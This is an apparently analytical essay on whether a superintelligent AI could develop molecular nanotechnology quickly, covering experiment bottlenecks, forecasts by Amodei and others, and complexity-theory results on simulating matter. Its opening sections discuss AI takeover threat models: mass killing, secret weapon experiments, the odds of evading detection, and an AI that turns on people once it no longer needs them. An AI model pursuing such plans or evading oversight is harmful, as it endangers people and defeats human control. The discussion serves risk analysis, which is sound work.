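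An AI would not need new science to kill a great many people. titotal thought a weapon that works on everyone would require an impossibly detailed model of the human body, but readers pointed out that some existing dangers are known to be deadly without one. *Contra EY* accepts that existing means of mass killing are a danger, but replies that people could already use them, so AI would at worst increase the risk "somewhat" in the short term. One critic objected that this is far too mild, saying they would be much more worried if a government set out to kill everyone. That seems right, and an AI could be at least as capable and determined as a government.

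The nanobots post has a better answer. Most of these methods would leave the AI with nobody to make its chips or supply its electricity, so an AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to wait. But that reason would not stop an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, or one that caused a disaster by accident.

### What follows for a takeover

If titotal is right, an AI that wanted to take over using new molecular technology would have to run experiments, which would slow it down. A plan that worked entirely by calculation might take days or weeks. Experiments require premises, equipment and staff, and when a prototype fails, someone has to find out why. A nanofactory could speed up many of these experiments, but that doesn't help an AI that is still trying to build its first nanofactory.

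The AI would also make more mistakes. Even a perfect reasoner will sometimes be wrong if it has to work with approximate models and incomplete information. Experiments can correct such errors, but some errors can't be undone. titotal gives the example of a laboratory janitor who becomes suspicious and reports what is going on.

Each experiment gives people another chance to notice the plan. If every experiment independently had a 2% chance of exposing it (again, an invented number), the chance of discovery would be 18% after ten experiments and 98% after 200. titotal concludes that watching for suspicious experiments, with the help of other AI systems, could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. The nanobots post argues that developers could delay nanobots by years if they wanted to and had some cooperation from the rest of the world, and could use that time to study very capable AI systems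 and make them safer.

These benefits depend on what people do and on how many experiments the AI needs. If nobody is watching, the chance of discovery may be close to zero even after 200 experiments. *10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that even a superintelligence may need trial and error to develop nanotechnology, but suggests that the trials could be quick or cheap. In that case, ruling out one-shot design would give people little extra time. The nanobots post also expects its argument to weaken as robots improve, factories become more automated, and researchers learn more about nanomachines and biology.

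The argument does not rule out a threat from an AI that gains power slowly or openly. *Contra EY* is skeptical about nanofactories but still predicts that AI will eventually kill everyone. In its forecast, AI that matches people appears around 2040 and spends at least 30 years persuading them to let it run supply chains and complex experiments. It turns on them once it no longer needs their help. Such an AI could experiment openly, because people would have approved the experiments.

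Complexity theory also doesn't rule out AI systems as capable as the best human experts, since those experts exist. If governments and companies handed over their work, factories and weapons to many such systems, the systems could take control together without inventing anything new. The nanobots post agrees that an AI could take over human institutions by turning people against one another, although it would still need some of those people to keep it running.

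## The view that experiments stay necessary but intelligence reduces their number

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guesses that AI would achieve in five to ten years what biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He rejects as extreme both the forecast that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and the forecast that it would add very little because data and social factors set the pace of progress.

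Amodei is even open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The average pace would be about the same, but some experiments have to follow others, and a long chain of them doesn't fit into a single year. A decade leaves time for the chains to finish, and the AI could work on many of them at once.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

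The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei suggests applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five factors that could hold back a very intelligent AI.

| Factor | Amodei's examples |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments build on earlier ones |
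| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy |

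Physical laws are absolute, but Amodei expects intelligence to loosen the other constraints over time. For example, an AI might find a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

Genewein and colleagues similarly list six kinds of limit on superintelligence. Physics restricts how fast signals travel, how fast computers run and how much information fits into a given space. Logic leaves some questions without an answer. An AI would lack some facts and measure others imprecisely. Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are physically impossible. Complexity theory sets limits, though good approximations often beat its worst-case bounds. Finally, the physical world runs in real time, so the AI would have to wait for its experiments.

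The limits that physics sets on computation are usually too high to matter. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second. But these limits rule out the crudest methods. If processing each number required erasing one bit, the data centre could not process the 10⁸⁴ numbers in the wavefunction table for sodium chloride within the lifetime of the universe.

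The limit on experiments applies only to systems that the AI can't simulate precisely enough. Genewein and colleagues give the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples. A molecular machine in a beaker is simpler than any of these, so the limit may not apply to it.

Amodei argues from the history of biology that intelligence matters a great deal. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than random search. He also thinks many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, he says biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene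 editing.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In 1987, researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR but did not know what they did. In 2005, several groups compared them with viral DNA and guessed that the sequences helped bacteria resist infection. An experiment confirmed this in 2007. A smarter scientist might well have made the guess years earlier, since it came from comparing existing data, but someone would still have had to test it and do more experiments to turn CRISPR into a tool.

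Amodei has kept to this position in later statements. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, repeats that powerful AI may have to wait for the physical world to respond. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the next month, he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could process them, and called for quicker approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He puts more emphasis on slow institutions in these statements but doesn't withdraw any of the limits he listed in 2024.

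### Twenty experiments in a row

Suppose a project needs 20 experiments of two weeks each, and each one depends on the result of the one before. A human team that also spends two weeks thinking before each experiment needs 80 weeks. An AI that thinks ten times faster reduces this to 44 weeks, and one that thinks 100 times faster reduces it only to 40.4. Even with no thinking time, the project takes 40 weeks.

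The AI gains more if it can also reduce the number of experiments. An experiment with two equally likely results provides one bit of information, so 20 of them provide 20 bits. If the AI can design experiments with four equally likely results, each provides two bits, so ten are enough and the project takes 20 weeks. In a footnote, Amodei suggests a reduction of this kind, in which AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and use the second to settle the key questions.

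Running experiments in parallel can help too, even when each depends on the last. Suppose again that every experiment has two possible results, and that the AI knows in advance which experiment should follow each of them. It can run the first experiment and both possible second ones at the same time, then ignore the one it didn't need. It has completed two steps in two weeks, at the cost of one wasted experiment. It could also plan further ahead:

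| Steps completed at once | Total experiments | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 weeks |
| 2 | 30 | 20 weeks |
| 5 | 124 | 8 weeks |
| 10 | 2,046 | 4 weeks |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 2 weeks |

Planning a few steps ahead takes few experiments, but the number grows rapidly with each further step. The method also fails if a result surprises the AI, or if one experiment needs something that an earlier one produces. For example, a molecular machine must be made before anyone can measure how well it works. If the AI is working in secret, the extra experiments that save time also increase its risk of discovery. At the 2% risk per experiment assumed earlier, the total risk is 33% with 20 experiments and 92% with 124.

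### How much better choices can help

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* tries to calculate how much time an AI could save by choosing its experiments well. Its author, Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer, models research as testing a series of hypotheses, only a fraction *r* of which are productive. A researcher with intelligence *β*, a number between 0 and 1, picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks one at random, so the chance of a productive choice is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. The model assumes that every test takes the same time, whoever chose it.

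Luuk gives a superintelligence a *β* of 0.9 and a regular researcher 0.1. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the superintelligence picks a productive one 95% of the time and the researcher 55%, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times faster. If 1% are productive, the figures are 90.1% and 10.9%, and it is 8.3 times faster. Its advantage stays below ninefold, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, however rare productive hypotheses become.

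Luuk also ran simulations in which some discoveries had to come before others. In a physical project, where each test took 100 units of time, even an AI that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units on average. It needed only 9.4 in a digital project where each test took one unit. The length of the tests therefore limited how quickly the AI could finish. When Luuk added slow, mandatory approvals to the digital project, the superintelligence's advantage over the regular researcher dropped from 8.6 to 2.8. The superintelligence wasted little time on bad ideas, so most of its delay came from waiting for approval.

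The cap of nine depends on the value of *β* assumed for human researchers. If it is 0.009, the cap rises to 100, and in the simulations the advantage reached 55. Nobody has measured *β* for people or for a superintelligence. The model also assumes that the AI tests one hypothesis at a time, and it leaves out anything the AI might learn by reasoning alone.

Even if the model is right, it gives little reason to expect slow progress in general. The perfect chooser needed only about nine tests in each project, which would take 18 weeks if each test lasted two weeks, but only nine hours if each lasted an hour. Luuk's expectation that major breakthroughs will take months or years therefore depends mostly on how long he thinks physical tests last.

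### How long one experiment takes

People who expect nanotechnology to arrive quickly point out that molecules move fast. An experimenter could watch the protein kinesin take 10,000 steps in under a minute. If a molecular machine worked at a similar speed, the experimenter could soon tell whether it did its job.

But someone has to make the machine first. Luuk estimates that synthesising a candidate drug takes days to weeks. Amodei writes that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can also take days or weeks, with no obvious way to speed it up. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, the pace Amodei predicts for biology would require much faster experiments and better data. The speed of molecules therefore saves little time until the AI can make them quickly.

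Tests on people take far longer. In the interview with Patel, Amodei suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for faster trials, objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised this to 100%, companies would need a tenth as many trials for each successful drug, but each trial could take as long as before.

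Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict the effect on people unusually well. About 84% of the large final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. The trials cost $500 million to $1 billion each, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

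Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, adds that trials take about seven years and cost over a billion dollars per drug. She also notes that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for several decades, even though scientific tools improved enormously. This decline shows that better tools don't guarantee cheaper drugs, but it doesn't show that regulation is the reason. Companies may also have found the easiest drugs first.

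The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AlphaZero, a program that learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. AlphaZero could play any number of games against itself, but the cars had to learn on real roads, where safety limited how quickly companies could expand testing. They argue that much new knowledge, such as the effects of drugs and economic policies, will require experiments on people, which societies will not and should not allow AI developers to scale up rapidly.

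Designing a molecular machine falls somewhere between playing chess and driving. A prototype can fail in a test tube without hurting anyone, but no simulator reproduces chemistry as exactly as a computer reproduces the rules of chess.

These slower forecasts are mainly about how soon people will benefit from AI. Much of the delay comes from regulation, concern for safety and the time people take to change how they work. Amodei's forecast also assumes that the AI doesn't want to break the law or harm anyone. A hostile AI that was secretly developing a weapon could ignore many of these constraints, although the laboratories it hired might not. The AI would still have to wait for materials to arrive, reactions to finish and cells to grow.

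### Estimating one technology at a time

How many experiments an AI needs, and how long they take, will vary by technology. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters think hard about how capable AI will become, but rarely about how difficult particular inventions are. It proposes that forecasters first choose a technology and define it precisely. They would then specify how many AIs are working on it, how fast those AIs think, and what robots or other equipment they control. Finally, they would estimate how much time or what resources those AIs would need to develop the technology.

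An estimate of this kind can be useful even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs with the abilities of top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Smarter AIs might also succeed where these would fail, but in that case the estimate would at least show which extra abilities they would need.

Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system in an economy with plenty of robot labour. Binder found that the system could double in size in weeks. Detailed designs exist for nanotechnology, notably Drexler's, but Epoch AI knew of no estimate that combined such designs with explicit assumptions about AI.

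The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, which uses known science to work out whether a future technology is possible and how people might build it. For example, in 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. His equation gives a rocket's final speed, ignoring gravity and air resistance, as its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its mass with fuel to its mass without fuel.

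A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth. Burning hydrogen and oxygen can produce exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket has to weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at roughly one kilometre per second, it would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much. The difference is so large that Tsiolkovsky could use his equation to rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without a test flight. But engineers could not use the equation to work out how to build a pump or stop an engine from exploding, and they spent decades learning how from failed rockets.

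About 19 years before the first geostationary satellite, the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites, each above a fixed point on the equator, could relay radio and television around most of the world. He was right about the orbits, which follow from Newton's laws, but he expected the satellites to need crews, partly because the vacuum tubes in their radios would keep burning out.

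Epoch AI warns that it selected these examples to support its case, and that the record might look much worse if one could see all the failed attempts. It also says exploratory engineering is meant to show that some workable route to a technology exists, given enough resources, not to predict when anyone will complete it.

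## What complexity theory proves about physical systems

titotal argues that mathematics limits how accurately anyone can predict matter with a given amount of computing. Complexity theorists have proved several theorems that seem to support this. Most of them concern a system's ground state, the state with the lowest possible energy. Chemists often want to know its energy, because a molecule's usual shape is the arrangement of nuclei that makes this energy as low as possible.

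### BQP and QMA

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1 called superpositions. Describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, but measuring them reveals only one answer, so the computer can't find the right answer just by trying all 2ⁿ at once. The programmer has to make the right answer likely to appear. Peter Shor found a fast way to do this for factoring large numbers. Most researchers doubt that a quantum computer can solve NP-complete problems quickly.

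BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can check a proposed proof in polynomial time. The proof may itself be a quantum state. If the correct answer is yes, at least one proof must pass the check with probability at least two thirds. If it is no, every proof must fail with at least that probability. Most researchers believe that quantum computers cannot solve some QMA problems in polynomial time.

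The central theorem is about Hamiltonians, the mathematical objects that specify which energies a system can have. A Hamiltonian is *k*-local if it is a sum of terms that each involve at most *k* qubits. For instance, a term might add energy whenever two particular qubits are equal. In the local Hamiltonian problem, the input is a list of such terms and two energies, *a* and *b*. The task is to decide whether the system's lowest energy, called its ground-state energy, is at most *a* or above *b*, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. The number of terms and their strengths may grow polynomially with the number of qubits, while *a* and *b* stay a fixed distance apart.

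Alexei Kitaev proved that this problem is QMA-complete for *k* = 5, which means it is in QMA and at least as hard as every other problem in that class. Kempe, Kitaev and Regev proved the same for *k* = 2 in *The Complexity of the Local Hamiltonian Problem*. For *k* = 1 it is easy, because one can minimise the energy of each qubit separately. The problem remains QMA-complete even for particles in a line that interact only with their neighbours, according to *Entanglement Theory and the Quantum Simulation of Many-Body Physics* (2008), although an ordinary computer can quickly solve the non-quantum version of this case.

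### How to build a puzzle into a material

A very large Sudoku can be encoded as a physical system by using a few qubits to represent the number in each square and adding one unit of energy for every broken rule. The ground-state energy is then zero if the puzzle has a solution and at least one if it doesn't. Anyone who could always calculate ground-state energies quickly could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

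Kitaev had to encode a quantum computer that checks a quantum proof. His construction uses two groups of qubits. One group holds the computer's memory, including the proof, and the other is a clock that counts the steps of the check from 0 to *T*. The Hamiltonian adds energy in these situations:

- The clock reads 0, but part of the memory that should be blank is not.
- The memory at one clock reading does not follow from the memory at the previous reading by the correct step of the program.
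- The clock reads *T*, but the program has rejected the proof.

To avoid all these penalties, the qubits must be in a superposition of *T* + 1 snapshots of a successful check, one for each clock reading. If some proof passes with probability above 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is small, the ground-state energy is below *ε*. If every proof passes with probability below *ε*, the ground-state energy is above ¾ − *ε*. Calculating the energy therefore reveals whether a valid proof exists, even if nobody has found one.

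A material with the interactions in Kitaev's construction would be very strange. Each interaction would have to match one step of a particular proof-checking program, and the interactions' strengths would have to differ enormously. If the program has 1,000 steps, a state can spread its errors over all of them and incur only about five millionths of the nominal energy penalty for a wrong step. The construction therefore makes that penalty at least hundreds of thousands of times stronger than the penalty for a proof that the program rejects.

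The theorem also concerns very precise answers. *Near-Optimal Bounds on the Density of Low-Energy States of k-Local Hamiltonians* (2026) explains that, unless BQP equals QMA, no fast quantum algorithm can always find the ground-state energy with an error that shrinks polynomially as the system grows. Researchers are still looking for better algorithms for cases where larger errors are acceptable.

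### From qubits to electrons

Schuch and Verstraete (2007) extended these results to density functional theory in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*. The theory's formula for the ground-state energy includes a universal functional, which is the same for every system of electrons. They proved that a fast and accurate way to compute this functional would let an ordinary computer solve every problem in QMA in polynomial time.

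Schuch and Verstraete's proof uses electrons that hop between the sites of a square grid, in a magnetic field that varies from site to site. The pattern of the field encodes the puzzle. The universal functional would let one quickly find the ground-state energy of any such grid, so computing the functional must be at least as hard as solving the hardest of these puzzles. This holds for errors that shrink polynomially as the number of electrons grows. They add that much lower accuracy is usually enough in practice, and that the method is "indeed a highly successful" one.

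Molecules don't normally sit in a magnetic field that changes from atom to atom. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021) proves a hardness result without such a field. It restricts electrons to a fixed list of orbitals, the shapes an electron's wavefunction may take, as chemists do in real calculations. It proves that finding the ground-state energy of a given number of electrons in a given list of orbitals, again with a polynomially small error, is QMA-complete.

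In this proof, the shapes of the orbitals encode the puzzle, and there are no atomic nuclei. Real electrons would fly apart without nuclei, so O'Gorman and colleagues call their orbitals artificial. They left open whether the problem is still hard when the orbitals suit the molecule, as a chemist's would, or when the only forces on the electrons come from nuclei and from each other.

OpenAI applied an AI model to part of this question in September 2026. It then released papers from the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). According to *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling* (Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2026), one of these papers contains a claimed proof that finding the ground-state energy is QMA-hard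 even with real nuclei and no fixed list of orbitals. In that proof, every nucleus has a charge of one, like hydrogen's, and the positions of the nuclei encode the puzzle. The released papers are at different stages of verification, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of them.

The proof, if correct, brings the hardness result much closer to real physics, but the material is still artificial because the problem fixes the nuclei wherever the puzzle requires them. Real hydrogen atoms would move, and most would pair into ordinary hydrogen molecules.

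A system must also have enough variable details to encode the puzzle. *Computational Complexity and Energy Landscapes of Coulomb Crystals* (2026) studies electric charges that repel one another in a trap. If the trap is always the same, the input is little more than the number of charges and the desired precision, so one could in principle look up a near-optimal arrangement in a reasonably short table. The paper uses this to show that finding such an arrangement is NP-hard only if the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of complexity classes, collapses, which most researchers consider very unlikely. A pure crystal likewise has few details that could encode a puzzle, while a large molecule made of many different parts has more.

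### Folding on a grid and the undecidable gap

The best-known hardness theorems for proteins use a simplified model, in which a protein is a chain of beads on a grid and each bead either avoids water or attracts it. The best fold has the most contacts between water-avoiding beads that are not next to each other in the chain. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard. Their proof constructs special sequences that encode a puzzle, so it is consistent with AlphaFold's success on natural proteins.

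The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a system's ground state and its next state up. (It differs from the band gap, which concerns the energies available to single electrons.) Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that determining whether a material has a spectral gap is uncomputable, not just intractable, because no algorithm can do it for every material. They constructed a family of two-dimensional grids of quantum particles in which the answer depends on whether a particular computer program eventually stops, so an algorithm that always found the answer would solve the halting problem. For some of these materials, the usual axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap.

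The theorem applies to infinitely large materials. For a finite one, a computer could in principle calculate all the energies and compare the lowest two. The molecular machine has a few thousand atoms, so its spectral gap is computable, though perhaps intractable. The theorem matters more for someone who simulates small samples to predict how a bulk material behaves. However large the sample, the gap could still disappear in a larger one, and no general formula gives the size at which it is safe to stop.

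Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, later extended the result to chains of particles. But *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) finds that the undecidable behaviour of such chains is unstable. If slight impurities destroy it, experimenters are unlikely to come across it by accident.

### Soap films and diamonds

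Matter seems to settle easily into ground states that are hard to compute. In *P=NP*, Bringsjord and Taylor used soap films to argue that nature can solve NP-hard problems. When two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped in soapy water and taken out, a film forms that connects the pegs, supposedly by the shortest possible network. Finding this network is NP-hard, but the procedure takes two steps however many pegs there are. Since a computer can simulate classical physics with only a polynomial slowdown, they concluded that P equals NP.

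In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson describes doing the experiment with two glass plates, copper rods and three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs, the soap film usually formed the shortest network, but it failed more often with more pegs. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a completely different network, and sometimes the film didn't connect all of them. Even with four or five pegs, the film could take around ten seconds to settle.

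The film stops at a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change can improve. Aaronson compares it to a rock in a mountain crevice, which stays there because it would have to roll up over the edge before it could roll lower. Diamond is another example. Carbon has less energy as graphite at ordinary pressure, but diamond doesn't noticeably turn into graphite.

There is therefore no reason from nature to think that the hard cases are easy. A material that encoded a hard puzzle would probably get stuck, like the soap film, and might end up in a different state each time someone made it. This weakens the theorems as an argument against a superintelligence, since the AI wouldn't need to know a ground state that its machine would never reach. The AI would also have good reason to avoid such materials, because engineers can't use a part that settles into a different shape each time.

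Aaronson thinks proteins probably evolved not to have misleading local minima, since a protein that folds unpredictably could harm the organism that relies on it. Some proteins still misfold, such as the prions that cause mad cow disease. He also points out that there is no particular reason to expect an artificial protein designed to encode a hard puzzle to fold quickly or reliably. An AI could rely on easy folding only if the proteins it designed were similar enough to natural ones, or if it had other grounds to expect them to fold well.

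### How hard typical molecules are

These theorems are about the hardest inputs, so they don't prove that any particular molecule is hard to simulate. Worst-case hardness can matter little in practice. For example, chemists use the Hartree–Fock method, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others, every day, even though finding the best Hartree–Fock solution is NP-complete in general. Density functional theory, the most widely used method of all, is also NP-complete in the worst case, even with an approximate functional (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, *The computational complexity of density functional theory*, 2013).

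Most molecules are weakly correlated, meaning that treating their electrons as almost independent is a good starting point. Leimkuhler and colleagues designed a quantum algorithm for these molecules that starts from the Hartree–Fock solution, which is easy to prepare, and slowly switches on the full repulsion between electrons. If the spectral gap stays open throughout and the change is slow enough, the qubits remain in the ground state. Strongly correlated molecules often have very small gaps, so the change would have to be extremely slow.

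The algorithm can provably reach any fixed accuracy in a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*⁴·⁸, where *n* is the number of orbitals, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 28. The proof assumes that the Hartree–Fock calculation is quick, that the total energy grows in proportion to the size of the molecule, and that the gap never falls below some fixed value, however large the molecule. Approximate calculations testing the last assumption, on chains of up to 64 units of alanine, a building block of proteins, showed no sign that the gap closed.

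This is good evidence that the worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary molecules, at least for an AI with a quantum computer. But strongly correlated molecules are rare only "at equilibrium geometries", meaning in their resting shapes. The molecular machine has to make chemical bonds, which means moving atoms through arrangements where the electrons may be strongly correlated. Bond-making, the most important step of its work, could therefore be harder to calculate than the machine's shape.

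A good guess at the ground state also makes the problem much easier. A guess is good enough if the chance that measuring it gives the ground state shrinks no faster than polynomially as the system grows. Estimating the energy is then BQP-complete instead of QMA-complete, according to *Physically-Motivated Guiding States for Local Hamiltonians* (2025). But small errors in a guess compound. If a guess has a 99% chance of being right for each of 1,000 separate parts, its chance of being right for the whole system is about 1 in 23,000. Finding a better guess can itself be QMA-hard.

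Other kinds of structure help less. *Rounding Almost Commuting Hamiltonians* (2026) shows that a two-local problem drops from QMA to NP, which is still hard in the worst case, if the terms of the Hamiltonian almost commute. Terms almost commute, roughly, when measuring one barely disturbs the others. Temperature might also matter, because a machine in warm water is not in its ground state. *On the complexity of estimating ground state entanglement and free energy* (2025) notes that researchers have no equally clean way to build hard problems into systems at a fixed temperature. This gap in what they can prove doesn't mean that warm systems are always easy.

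Results on typical cases are much scarcer than results on worst cases. In *Barriers to dequantization of near-term molecular electronic structure methods*, Leimkuhler and Whaley (2025) proved that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum circuits for calculating molecular energies, assuming a stronger version of P ≠ NP. To rule out a broad set of shortcuts based on sampling, they also had to assume that a related mathematical problem is hard on average. Their result limits how well an ordinary computer can imitate those circuits, but a completely different method might still find the energy of the same molecule.

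### Predicting what a molecule does and finding one that does it

The designer of a molecular machine usually wants to solve the forward problem, which is to predict what the machine will do over the next second or hour, starting from a state she can prepare. A quantum computer can simulate how a quantum system changes, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the system and the length of time. Predicting what matter does in a given time is therefore in BQP, even where finding its ground state is not. For example, an accurate simulation of a soap film would get stuck short of the minimum area whenever the real film does.

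But *All Non-Contextual Pauli Hamiltonians are Free-Fermion in Disguise* (2026) notes that the forward problem is also BQP-complete. An ordinary computer could solve every case of it in polynomial time only if quantum computers had no large advantage over ordinary ones, which few researchers believe. There are probably systems that an experimenter could watch for one second but an ordinary computer could not simulate in any practical time. For such a system, an AI without a quantum computer would have to do the experiment or find a different design. This is complexity theory's strongest support for titotal's view, although it too concerns the worst cases.

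Some predictions would be slow even on a quantum computer. Leimkuhler and colleagues estimate that a machine with about 44,000 physical qubits would need 142 seconds to simulate one short time step of a system with 40 spin-orbitals, each of which can hold one electron. Even if each step covered a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), which is a generous assumption, simulating one nanosecond would take four and a half years. The molecular machine has thousands of times more electrons than this system. Faster hardware and better algorithms could greatly reduce the time needed.

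The designer also faces the inverse problem of finding a molecule that does what she wants. This can be hard even when it is easy to predict what a given molecule will do. For example, suppose an electronic circuit connects 100 switches to a lamp on a panel. Given the positions of the switches, anyone can follow the wiring to work out whether the lamp lights up. Finding positions that light the lamp may mean searching through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the general problem, for circuits of any size, is NP-complete. The panel is a physical object, so a method that quickly solved every inverse problem about physical objects would also quickly solve every problem in NP.

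Proving that a problem is NP-complete does not establish how slow the best search must be. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026, AI models produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about this. Blind search, in which the only way to learn about a candidate is to test it, has a firmer limit. If one candidate in *N* works, an ordinary computer needs about *N* tests. Aaronson explains that a quantum computer needs about √*N*, and that no quantum algorithm can do much better.

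Suppose an AI could make a million perfect predictions a second. A blind search would take roughly this long:

| Share of candidates that work | Ordinary search | Quantum search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 1 second | 1 millisecond |
| 1 in 10¹² | 12 days | 1 second |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 3 million years | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁶ years | 32 years |

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and about 10¹³⁰ different chains of 100 are possible. If only one of them worked, even the quantum search would need about 10⁶⁵ predictions to find it. If one in a trillion worked, a computer could easily find one, but a laboratory that had to make and test every candidate would have no realistic chance. In that case, accurate simulation would help the AI far more than a faster laboratory would.

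Good designers rarely search blindly, because most problems have some structure they can use. For example, a biologist can find a strand of DNA that sticks to a given strand by pairing every A with a T and every C with a G. A candidate that partly works can also show where to look next, which is how evolution improves proteins without trying them all. A superintelligence would presumably be much better than people at finding such structure. Complexity theory can't determine how much of it there is among molecular machines, or what share of the possible designs would work, because those are questions about chemistry.

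## Whether better algorithms can remove the barrier

The hardness theorems for physical systems show only how hard one problem is relative to others. Kitaev proved that finding ground-state energies is at least as hard as every other problem in QMA, but nobody has proved that any problem in QMA takes a long time to solve. Researchers assume that some do, because decades of work have produced no fast algorithm. Such assumptions can be false, and AI systems refuted several well-known ones in October 2026.

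### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, NP-complete problems might be much easier than they look. The best algorithm for one could take 2 to the power of √*n* steps instead of 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100, that is about a thousand steps instead of 10³⁰.

In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption about an NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant *c* above zero, no algorithm can solve every such formula in 2^(*cn*) steps. The constant could be small, but even if it were 0.01, every 100 extra variables would at least double the time in the long run.

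Researchers have used ETH to show that other problems are hard too. If a fast algorithm for a scheduling problem would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, then ETH implies that the scheduling problem has no fast algorithm. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such published results in the hundreds, if not thousands.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had refuted it, and released the paper *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared at almost the same time. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm in Anthropic's paper ten days earlier, writing 14 million tokens (fragments of words) with no human input. The proof also exists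 in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Both algorithms take 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, where the O hides a constant factor. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for every positive *c*, a running time that ETH had ruled out. The algorithms also count the choices that satisfy the formula, which is harder than deciding whether any exist.

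### How the method works

One can count the solutions by turning each clause into a small table, with a 1 for every combination of values that satisfies it and a 0 for the one that doesn't. For any choice of values, the matching entries multiply to 1 if every clause holds and to 0 otherwise. Adding up these products over all 2ⁿ choices gives the number of solutions. Linked tables like these form a tensor network, which physicists use to simulate quantum systems.

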